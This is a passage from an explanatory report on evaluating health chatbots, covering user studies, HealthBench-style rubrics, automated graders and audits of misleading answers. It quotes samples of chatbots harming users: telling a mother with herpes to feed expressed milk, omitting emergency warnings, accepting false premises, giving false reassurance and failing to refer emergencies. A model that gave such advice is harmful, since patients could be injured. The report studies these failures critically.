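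All three models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, but one of the Oxford researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave 45 vignettes to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the case needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Some models that reason before answering, such as o4-mini, were better at recognising cases that people could manage themselves.

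Kopka and colleagues tested models without any users, so their results measure the quality of the advice, not what people do with it. A more capable model would not necessarily lose less accuracy in conversation with users. In the Oxford study, Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions when tested alone but mentioned a relevant one most often when talking to participants, although the differences between models in conversation are close to the margin of error.

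A third objection is that the control group could search the web. This is a stricter test than comparing chatbots with no help at all, but it is the right one for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or do what they already do. However, the result comes from a country where people can consult the free and reliable NHS website. In places with worse alternatives, people using the same chatbots might have done better than the control group.

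Patients may not need to name a condition. The student with the headache needs to get to hospital, whatever he thinks is wrong. Disposition is therefore the more important outcome, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to it.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Having a second language model play the patient is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o each vignette and telling it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

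The scores from simulated patients were too high, and they also did little to show a developer which cases would go wrong. A vignette's score with simulated patients only weakly predicted how often real participants would choose the right disposition, and it did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did.

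*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem outside health. The researchers compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. This made the systems being tested look more successful than they were.

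Even a chatbot that scores very high in simulated conversations needs to be tested with people. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that followed medical flowcharts correctly 99.1% of the time in 37,200 synthetic tests. These results are useful evidence that the software works, but they can't show what would happen with a person who forgets to mention when the pain started.

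### Newer models and real patients

Several later trials involved people with their own health problems. These trials provide evidence about each step separately. But none of those described here repeats the Oxford comparison with people's usual sources, so they can't show whether the gap has closed for models from 2025 and 2026.

The evidence on the first step is encouraging when the chatbot leads the interview. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four pressed for more information, and all four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version. The two that asked standard medical history questions included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions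 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions.

Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider to compare with the chatbot's suggestions. Some may already have known their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which would make the chatbot's task easier. Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot suggested, not what people believed or did afterwards.

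*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at a Boston clinic who talked to AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Among 98 patients, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the medical record eight weeks later in 90% of cases, and ranked it first in 56%. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. However, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, every patient had an appointment whatever AMIE wrote, and there was no control group, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have sent the right people to hospital.

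There is less evidence on the second step. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The chatbot, built on a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI, asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for those who used it on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The first group also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5).

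The drop in consultation length was measured, while the ratings came from patients who knew whether they had used the chatbot. But a shorter consultation is only better if nothing important is lost. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference in the doctors' notes on diagnosis, tests or treatment, which is reassuring, but they did not report whether patients recovered better.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what people did at their next appointment. In a Google app, 802 American adults used either a chatbot designed to prepare them for a visit or a plain one, both built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a survey straight afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who had used the visit-preparation chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the plain one.

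Two weeks later, the difference had almost disappeared. Among people who had seen a clinician, 72% of the first group (33 of 46) and 69% of the second (9 of 13) had raised the topics they had prepared. The original 866 conversations yielded only 59 reports of a visit, so the margin of error on that difference is about 28 percentage points, and the special version could have helped a lot or not at all.

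Another trial suggests that ratings can also miss a real change. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini with 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces. Half of them first received short video lessons on how to start, steer and end a conversation. Evaluators who didn't know which residents had received the lessons then scored the transcripts for how well each person understood their own health needs.

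| Mean score | With lessons | Without lessons | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of health needs, scored from transcripts | 2.95 | 2.34 | 0.54 |
| Usefulness, rated by participants | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.14 |

The lessons made nearly four times as much difference to the transcript score as to the participants' own ratings. One reason may be a ceiling effect, since people without lessons already rated the chatbot above 4. The lessons also led to longer conversations, which give an evaluator more chances to find signs of awareness. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial measures the value of teaching people to use it, not the value of the chatbot itself.

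### A chatbot that asks for context first

Lessons leave the work to the user, but a chatbot could instead ask for the information it needs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes how Google researchers developed one that does this, called the Wayfinding AI.

One participant's conversation with an early version shows why this can matter. He typed "Normal acceptable range of platelets", which looks like a general information question. The chatbot asked whether he had had a blood test, and he gave a count of 642,000, which is high. It asked about medicines in its first reply and again later, but several turns passed before he mentioned that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts. The chatbot then misread the order of his two results and treated his count as rising, until he explained that it had fallen to 425,000. Stating the normal range would have correctly answered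 the question he typed, but it would not have brought out his test results or his medication.

The researchers first interviewed 33 people in three small studies. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version of the chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In the second, only one of ten directly answered the chatbot's questions, because the questions were scattered through long replies and people thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then put the questions in one column and the best answer so far in another.

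In the final study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model it was based on, without knowing which was which. A specific clarifying question appeared in 88% of the Wayfinding AI's first replies and 8% of Gemini's.

| How participants judged the Wayfinding AI against Gemini | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
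| Helpfulness | Better | Better |
| Relevance of the questions it asked | Better | Better |
| Fit to the person's situation | Better | Better |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Better | Better |
| Efficiency | Better | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future question | Not asked | No clear preference |

"Relevance" here refers to the chatbot's questions, so the item on understanding the person's goal is closer to intent fulfilment. The Wayfinding AI did better on both, but participants did not clearly prefer it for next time, perhaps because answering questions takes effort. It may also suit some health questions more than others, since only conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the Wayfinding AI (4.96 turns against 3.29).

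The two chatbots also differed in layout, so some of the preference may be for the second column. The researchers told participants not to act on anything they read, so the study measured perceived helpfulness, not what people did. Together with the results from Breda and colleagues, this study suggests that asking for context can improve both diagnostic accuracy and ratings. A trial like the Oxford one could test whether it also improves people's decisions.

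### A protocol for a live test

A live test can start with vignettes, so that every participant faces the same problem and clinicians can agree on the right decision in advance. Each vignette should describe a person's life, not just list symptoms. For the woman on apixaban, it could mention the tooth, the tablets, a letter about her kidneys and a holiday next month, and leave the participant to decide what is relevant. The software should block copying and pasting, since a participant who pastes in the whole vignette skips that decision.

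Three groups make it possible to separate the two steps.

| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Usual sources | Anything they would use at home |
| Live chat | The chatbot, with no script or suggested questions |
| Prepared answer | The chatbot's reply to the full vignette |

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the chatbot improves on what people do now. Comparing live chat with the prepared answer shows how much worse people choose when they have to explain the problem themselves. If people with the prepared answer still choose worse than the chatbot advised, the shortfall comes from how they act on the answer. The researchers should record which sources the first group used, because search engines may now show an AI-written answer above the results.

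The main outcome should be what participants decide to do. They could state what they would do with the tablets on each day up to Thursday, whom they would contact and when. Researchers should report decisions that are too cautious separately from those that are not cautious enough, because the former could lead to an unnecessary phone call and the latter to a stroke. Participants can rate intent fulfilment and helpfulness after deciding, so that the ratings don't influence the decision. Researchers can then report how many people made a dangerous choice after an answer they found very helpful.

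If 43% of people choose correctly with their usual sources, as in the Oxford study, detecting a rise to 53% with 80% power takes about 390 responses per group. If each person answers two vignettes, the study would need slightly more responses, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Real patients should come next, with a clinician watching for emergencies, as in the AMIE study. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a practical way to create a control group. At a public hospital in Sichuan, the researchers randomised access to a chatbot when patients booked an appointment online. Everyone in such a trial has a visit coming up, and hospital records can show who attended and what happened next. To detect a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who raise their prepared topics, researchers would need about 300 people with visits in each of two groups. If they relied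 on a follow-up survey instead, they would need nearly 9,000 conversations to reach that number at the response rate that Tan and colleagues had.

Coding the transcripts shows why a decision went wrong. Before the study, clinicians list the facts the right advice depends on, such as the woman's kidney function. Coders then record the following for each conversation.

| What to code | Options |
|---|---|
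| Each key fact | Volunteered at once, volunteered later, given when asked, asked for but not given, never came up |
| An unsafe plan in the user's message | Corrected, ignored, encouraged |
| The chatbot's final advice | Matches the agreed decision, too cautious, not cautious enough, unclear |
| The participant's decision | Follows the advice, departs from it for the better, departs from it for the worse |

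The row on unsafe plans follows *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which examines whether models correct a dangerous plan and ask the key questions before giving advice. About 200 randomly chosen transcripts would give each percentage a margin of error of at most 7 points, compared with about 18 for the 30 transcripts that the Oxford researchers read. Two people should code each transcript, and both should code the conversation without knowing what the participant decided, because a coder who knows that someone stayed at home with a brain haemorrhage will easily blame whichever question the chatbot failed to ask.

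## Replacing patient raters with rubrics and automated graders

Two people can code 200 transcripts once, but a developer can't repeat that work after every change to a chatbot. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Developers also test versions that never reach the public. If three patients each spent two minutes on every answer, scoring 5,000 answers would take 500 hours of patients' time per version.

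Many developers therefore use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used such a grader, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### From written criteria to a score

A rubric lists what an answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. Rubrics for individual questions seem to work better than general ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues that found this outside medicine. An automated grader reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. A program repeats this for every criterion and adds up the points. Finally, people mark a sample of the same answers, and the researchers compare these marks with the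 grader's.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and TechRound explains that each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, grades the replies. A reply's score is based on the points it earned relative to the most it could have earned, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

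The invented rubric below applies this method to three replies to the woman who asks whether to stop apixaban before her tooth extraction. The third reply gives all the right advice but then adds that she can skip Wednesday's tablets if nobody at the surgery answers the phone.

| Criterion | Points | Short, safe reply | Technical reply | Full reply with a dangerous tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to stop the tablets on her own | +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
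| Tells her to call the dental surgery before Thursday | +8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mentions kidney function | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says plainly that stopping can cause a stroke | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Avoids unexplained medical terms | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests skipping doses without checking first | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Total out of 30 | | 26 | 15 | 20 |
| Score | | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The maximum is 30 because only the positive points count towards it. The third reply scores higher than the technical one, although it is the only one of the three that encourages her to skip doses. Enough good advice can outweigh one dangerous sentence in the total score, so researchers should report both the total and how often replies incur the serious penalties.

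Penalties can also separate models that are otherwise similar. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two industry tests, on pathology reports and clinical trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the difference between the leading models.

### Published scores and why they are hard to compare

According to an OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench, and o3, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 scored 31.6%.

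LLM Reference, a website that tracks model scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1 on HealthBench Hard in June 2026. That score is adjusted for length, presumably because longer replies have more chances to meet criteria. The raw score was 31.1, no better than o3's. But the listing doesn't record the grader or test set-up, so comparing the two models this way can't show whether models have stopped improving on hard questions.

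A successor, HealthBench Professional, tests clinical tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 on its own, according to a chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians' replies scored 43.7, even though physicians also wrote the criteria. A score in the forties doesn't mean a reply is mostly wrong, because a rubric can list more than a competent doctor would put in one answer.

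Changing the grader changes the scores, by an amount that depends on the criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as graders. Gemma was more lenient on criteria that physicians had written for one conversation, but stricter on HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, so a developer who upgrades the grader needs to regrade the old answers.

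### How closely graders match clinicians

To check the HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, physicians marked 29,511 replies against the 34 consensus criteria. The grader's marks matched theirs with a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria; a perfect grader scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. In the *MeditronFO* analysis, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, and the physicians scored only 0.672 when compared with one another.

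A good grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, which is a low bar because physicians often disagree. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same mark on 75.6% of items. Their total scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, more than the gap between the safe and dangerous replies in the apixaban example.

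Some of this disagreement is avoidable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but rubrics for individual treatment questions should still come with the patient's relevant facts.

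The check on GPT-4.1 also left out most of the criteria that go into a score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, 85% were each specific to one conversation, and the physicians' marks don't cover criteria of that kind.

In healthcare more widely, the review by Li and colleagues found a median agreement of 83% between automated graders and experts across 13 studies. The figure depends on how agreement is defined. In one study, a grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The review also lists common biases, noting that graders may give higher marks to long or fluent answers, to whichever answer comes first, and to answers from related models. Researchers can shuffle the answers and hide their source, but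 a grader from the same family as the chatbot may still miss errors that both models tend to make.

Using several automated graders helps only if people also check them. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models grade the same answers to mental health questions. Their agreement was close to chance (average kappa 0.118). Two of the graders gave opposite, statistically significant results about how writing style affected the advice. Larger models would probably agree more, but graders can agree more without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the rubrics made graders agree more with one another but not with people.

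### Ranking 28 systems on hospital questions

Automated scoring doesn't always need a rubric or a language model grader. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested programs that measure how similar an answer is to a reference text. They took 100 questions posted online about a hospital stay and paired each with an excerpt from a matching clinical note. Twenty-eight AI systems answered every question in up to 75 words, producing 2,800 answers. Three medical students, from a pool of 26, judged whether each answer addressed the question, used the note and drew on general medical knowledge.

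The researchers then ranked the systems by the students' ratings and by each automated measure. BERTScore, which estimated how close the systems' answers were in meaning to clinicians' answers, came closest to the students' ranking on addressing the question. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, about 78% of the 378 pairs of systems would be in the same order in both rankings.

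The abstract calls this a close match. It is close enough to discard the weakest systems, but more than one in five pairs are still in the wrong order. The researchers found the measures more reliable for ranking systems than for judging single answers, and they don't recommend replacing human review where safety is at stake.

The reference text mattered a great deal. When it consisted of sentences from the clinical note instead of clinicians' answers, BERTScore's ranking conflicted with the students'. Many poor answers were very similar to the note because they reworded it without addressing the question.

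Writing a hundred reference answers takes much less work than collecting 2,800 reviews. But the same study suggests that human rating can also take less work. Using one student's rating per answer ranked the systems almost identically to using all three (tau 0.96), partly because the one rating was among the three. A developer who only wants to rank systems may therefore need fewer patient ratings than expected, if there are many questions.

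The students also stood in for the people who had asked the questions. In one case, someone wanted to know whether the antibiotics given to their 88-year-old mother had been necessary. The clinician rephrased the question as why she had been given them. The clinician's reference answer covers both questions, but a system could explain why she was given antibiotics without addressing the relative's doubt about whether she needed them.

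### Google's five principles

Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) developed a framework called SHARP for a Fitbit chatbot that answers questions about sleep, exercise and heart rate. Their paper, *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describes how Google combines human raters with automated graders.

| Principle | Example of what raters judge | Human raters |
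|---|---|---|
| Safety | How much harm could follow if the user acted on the reply | Clinical |
| Helpfulness | How helpful the reply was, from "not at all" to "extremely" | General |
| Accuracy | Whether the reply contains factual errors | Both |
| Relevance | Whether the reply addresses every part of the question | General |
| Personalisation | Whether the reply uses the person's data correctly | General |

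Google defines relevance as how well the reply matches the user's intent, so it corresponds to intent fulfilment. The 18 general raters were aged 20 to 40 and had at least a bachelor's degree. The 15 clinical raters were physicians and scientists. Automated graders assessed replies on all five principles.

Interactive training raised the median agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.22 to 0.80. Some of that gain may come from raters learning Google's idea of a helpful reply, which users might not share. When about 13,300 people tried the chatbot, they complained that it told them obvious things and couldn't remember previous conversations, problems that earlier testing had missed. Winslow and colleagues recommend automated graders for well-defined criteria and people for subjective ones such as helpfulness. They leave open whether raters' helpfulness scores predict users'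 satisfaction.

A later Google experiment, which gave Gemini patients' health records, shows how an automated grader can mislead a developer. Clinicians found answers based on a short summary of the record about as helpful as those based on the full notes, which added thousands of words. On the same questions, Sayres and colleagues found that the automated grader scored helpfulness significantly higher with the full notes (0.95) than with the summary (0.85).

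### Whose judgement the grader copies

Physicians write OpenAI's health criteria and check the results. They have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies. In one comparison of 3,500 replies, a physician panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians on several qualities, including "health decision helpfulness". These ratings are good evidence about accuracy and missed warning signs, but on helpfulness they show only what physicians think would help someone else decide.

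Patients and oncologists may judge the same reply very differently. In the study of messages from people with cancer, a grader that matched the oncologists perfectly would have rated nearly all of GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions complete, although the patients found most of them incomplete.

*ClinAlign* (2026) found a similar divide in a much larger set of conversations. The researchers collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two AI answers that people had already chosen between, and asked three physicians to choose again. The physicians agreed with one another more often than with the original choices, which the researchers attribute to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. Still, the physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of the pairs. The researchers used the physicians' majority choice as the standard, which makes sense for accuracy but discards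 the original users' judgement of which answer served them better.

Very few studies compare automated graders with lay people, and the closest one used lay raters instead of patients. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, had people in India write 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One woman who had given birth by caesarean asked whether she could have a normal delivery next time. Three models answered each question, and 23 native speakers rated the answers. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, also graded the answers on the same items.

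| Correlation for individual answers | Helpfulness and relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters and GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Lay raters and Sarvam-M | 0.021 | 0.113 |

The graders' helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to which answers people preferred. Noise in the lay ratings can't fully explain this. Even if only 30% of the variation in those ratings reflected real differences between answers, a perfect grader could still reach a correlation of about √0.3, or 0.55. The graders also gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which left little room to separate good answers from mediocre ones.

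The automated graders did better at ranking the three models. People and graders broadly agreed on the order by average score, with Llama 3.1 last. But when they compared answers in pairs, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M. A developer who relied on GPT-4o to choose between those two would have picked the one people liked less. Newer graders may do better, particularly in English, but confirming that requires comparing their ratings with patients' ratings.

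### When a grader is enough

An automated grader is adequate for screening. A team with ten versions of a chatbot can use one to remove those that miss emergencies or answer only half the question, then have patients compare the two or three that remain.

Automated grading is also well suited to catching regressions, where a new version does something worse than the old one. If the share of replies that send a person with stroke symptoms to hospital falls from 98% to 90%, the team can hold back the release without asking a patient. A grader that scores slightly too high will usually do so for both versions, so much of its error cancels out. This works less well if the new version writes much longer replies, because the grader may give longer replies higher scores.

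Automated graders can also score far more repeated answers to the same question than patients can, which helps catch rare failures that one or two answers would usually miss. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average. Clinicians should still check the answers a grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

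A patient panel is necessary to support a claim that patients find a chatbot helpful or that it answers what they wanted to know. Developers also need one before they offer a chatbot to a new group or in a new language, and when they change its tone, the length of its answers or how it handles treatment decisions. Running an automated grader on conversations with simulated patients can't replace the panel, because simulated patients behave differently from real ones and the grader adds its own errors.

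Patients can also help build a better grader. If people who contribute questions say why they are asking, researchers can turn each reason into a criterion. For the woman on apixaban, the criterion might be "Tells me what to do with Tuesday's tablets", which a physician could easily leave out.

The researchers can then have several patients rate about 200 answers that weren't used to develop the grader. A fair test is whether the grader matches a patient as well as another patient does, which is the comparison HealthBench makes with physicians. If the grader agrees with patients on 80% of the 200 answers, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 percentage points, or more if each patient rates many answers. The team should repeat the check whenever the grader changes or the chatbot's writing changes noticeably.

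## How chatbot answers mislead users and what reduces it

A rubric catches only the errors its writers thought of. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* points out that HealthBench deducts points for unsafe advice only if a physician listed that advice in advance. No list can include all possible bad advice, but evaluators who know how chatbot answers usually go wrong can write better criteria and choose more revealing questions.

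### Six kinds of misleading answer

The most obvious way a chatbot answer can mislead users is by stating something false. For that study, researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash in late 2024, "Can you breastfeed with herpes?" Gemini replied that a mother could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby from a bottle. The physician who checked the answer objected that the milk could infect the baby and that herpes is often fatal in infants.

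An omitted warning is harder to notice than a false statement, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Llama told the parent of a suicidal child to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and plans, but didn't add that a child who says yes needs to go to an emergency department. Some omissions endanger only some patients. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby without mentioning that babies under six months shouldn't drink water.

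Chatbots also accept false premises. *MedRedFlag* collects 1,103 posts from r/AskDocs in which the doctor corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who took insulin had stubbed her toe, which was now red, and asked how to remove a splinter she thought was in it. Because of her diabetes, someone needed to examine the toe promptly. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, although she had already said it was, and then explained how to remove it.

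Chatbots can show unjustified confidence in their wording as well as in the content of their answers. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, published in August 2026, compared four chatbots' answers to 40 scenarios with expert consensus. The coders had safety concerns about 25 of Gemini's answers and found overconfident wording in 19 of those. But careful wording didn't make an answer safe, since they also had concerns about 17 of Copilot's answers, none of which were overconfident. Sixteen of these raised concerns because they failed to send the person for an examination.

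False reassurance can keep people at home when they need urgent care. When asked about recognising heartburn, GPT-4o listed signs that supposedly made a heart problem unlikely, though it had no information about the person. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a larger test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each and compared its 960 responses with triage levels set by three physicians, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Paradigm's *ChatGPT Health fails to send patients to the emergency room* reports that ChatGPT Health didn't recommend the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI has changed its models since, so the figure may no longer hold.

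The opposite error is a false alarm. *MedRedFlag* describes a person whose smart ring recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute overnight. A physician replied that the reading couldn't be right, since anyone with that heart rate would be unresponsive. The chatbot called the rate dangerously low and suggested going to an emergency room.

An answer can also mislead through its sources. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a paper by Jeremy Snyder and colleagues in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*. They sent six chatbots a total of 540 queries from five cities, with questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The share of links to such businesses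 was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

Many clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments, so the share would probably be lower for questions about something like a broken wrist. The figures also count links, so they don't show how often an answer recommended a clinic or how many people would click. About one in six of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy the researchers hadn't asked about. They suspect that these clinics wrote pages about stem cells to attract search traffic, which would explain the links.

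### Error rates from provocative and ordinary questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to five chatbots for an audit published in *BMJ Open*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (April 2026) reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Two experts in each topic rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

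The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples, whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The milk question assumes there are benefits. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the highly problematic answers, about four in five. The chatbots did worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, and refused to answer only twice.

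This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure how often an ordinary patient gets a bad answer, and Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate the problem. The models were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022.

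The study with the breastfeeding question used ordinary questions like those people type into a search engine. The share of answers that physicians judged problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Llama. These rates aren't directly comparable to Tiller's 50%, because this study counted an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, which includes poor writing and failing to ask a necessary question. Only 5.0% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's were unsafe.

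All four chatbots gave problematic answers to nine of the 222 questions. If they had failed independently, we would expect only about two such questions. Some questions are hard to answer without more facts. For example, what to do about bleeding in pregnancy depends on how far along the pregnancy is. But a single physician rated all four answers to each question, so a strict physician could also have produced this pattern.

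A third audit falls between the two types. In June 2026, Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reported that chatbots answer everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. That report is based on *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* by Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who ran a week-long competition at the university in autumn 2024. Thirty-four students and staff submitted 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health questions. Two thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the rest from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the 2026 report was about models nearly two years old.

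Nine physicians scored the answers from 0 to 5, with one physician per answer. The 76% includes every answer rated at least "average" for validity, and only 56% were rated "high" or "very high". About a third scored 3 or more for possible harm, a much higher share than was unsafe in the breastfeeding study. One reason may be that prizes of up to $1,000 went to the participant whose submissions received the highest harm ratings as well as to the best entries, which gave people a reason to look for dangerous answers. GPT-4o did better than average, with 80.8% of its answers rated not harmful, but it supplied only 26 answers, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

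Three audits of chatbot answers to ordinary questions, all from autumn 2026, found less harm. They covered diabetic nerve pain (*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*), bladder cancer (*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*) and a wrist injury (*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*).

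| Type of question | Topic | Chatbots | Answers | Experts' findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative | Areas prone to misinformation | Five, February 2025 | 250 | 20% highly problematic |
| Mixed | Competition entries | Four, autumn 2024 | 212 | About 33% rated 3 or more out of 5 for harm |
| Ordinary | Primary care | Four, late 2024 | 888 | 5.0% to 13.5% unsafe, depending on the chatbot |
| Ordinary | Diabetic nerve pain | Five, including ChatGPT and Doubao | 300 | 9.3% unsafe or potentially unsafe, 2% with major concerns |
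| Ordinary | Bladder cancer | Five, including GPT-5.5 | 100 | None harmful |
| Ordinary | Wrist injury | Four, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44 | 18% inaccurate or misleading, none harmful |

Newer models are probably safer, but the lower rows are weak evidence of progress because the audits differ in topic and in what counts as harm, and the last two are small. With no harmful answers among 44, the true rate could still be almost 7%. In the bladder cancer study, Kimi and Gemini left out key information more often than the other chatbots, which a count of harmful statements doesn't capture. Putting the 222 primary care questions to current models, with the same definitions, would be a much better test of progress.

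### The bromide case

Audits count bad answers but don't show what happens to the people who receive them. Evidence of those effects is mostly anecdotal, and one widely reported case shows how hard it can be to reconstruct what a chatbot told someone.

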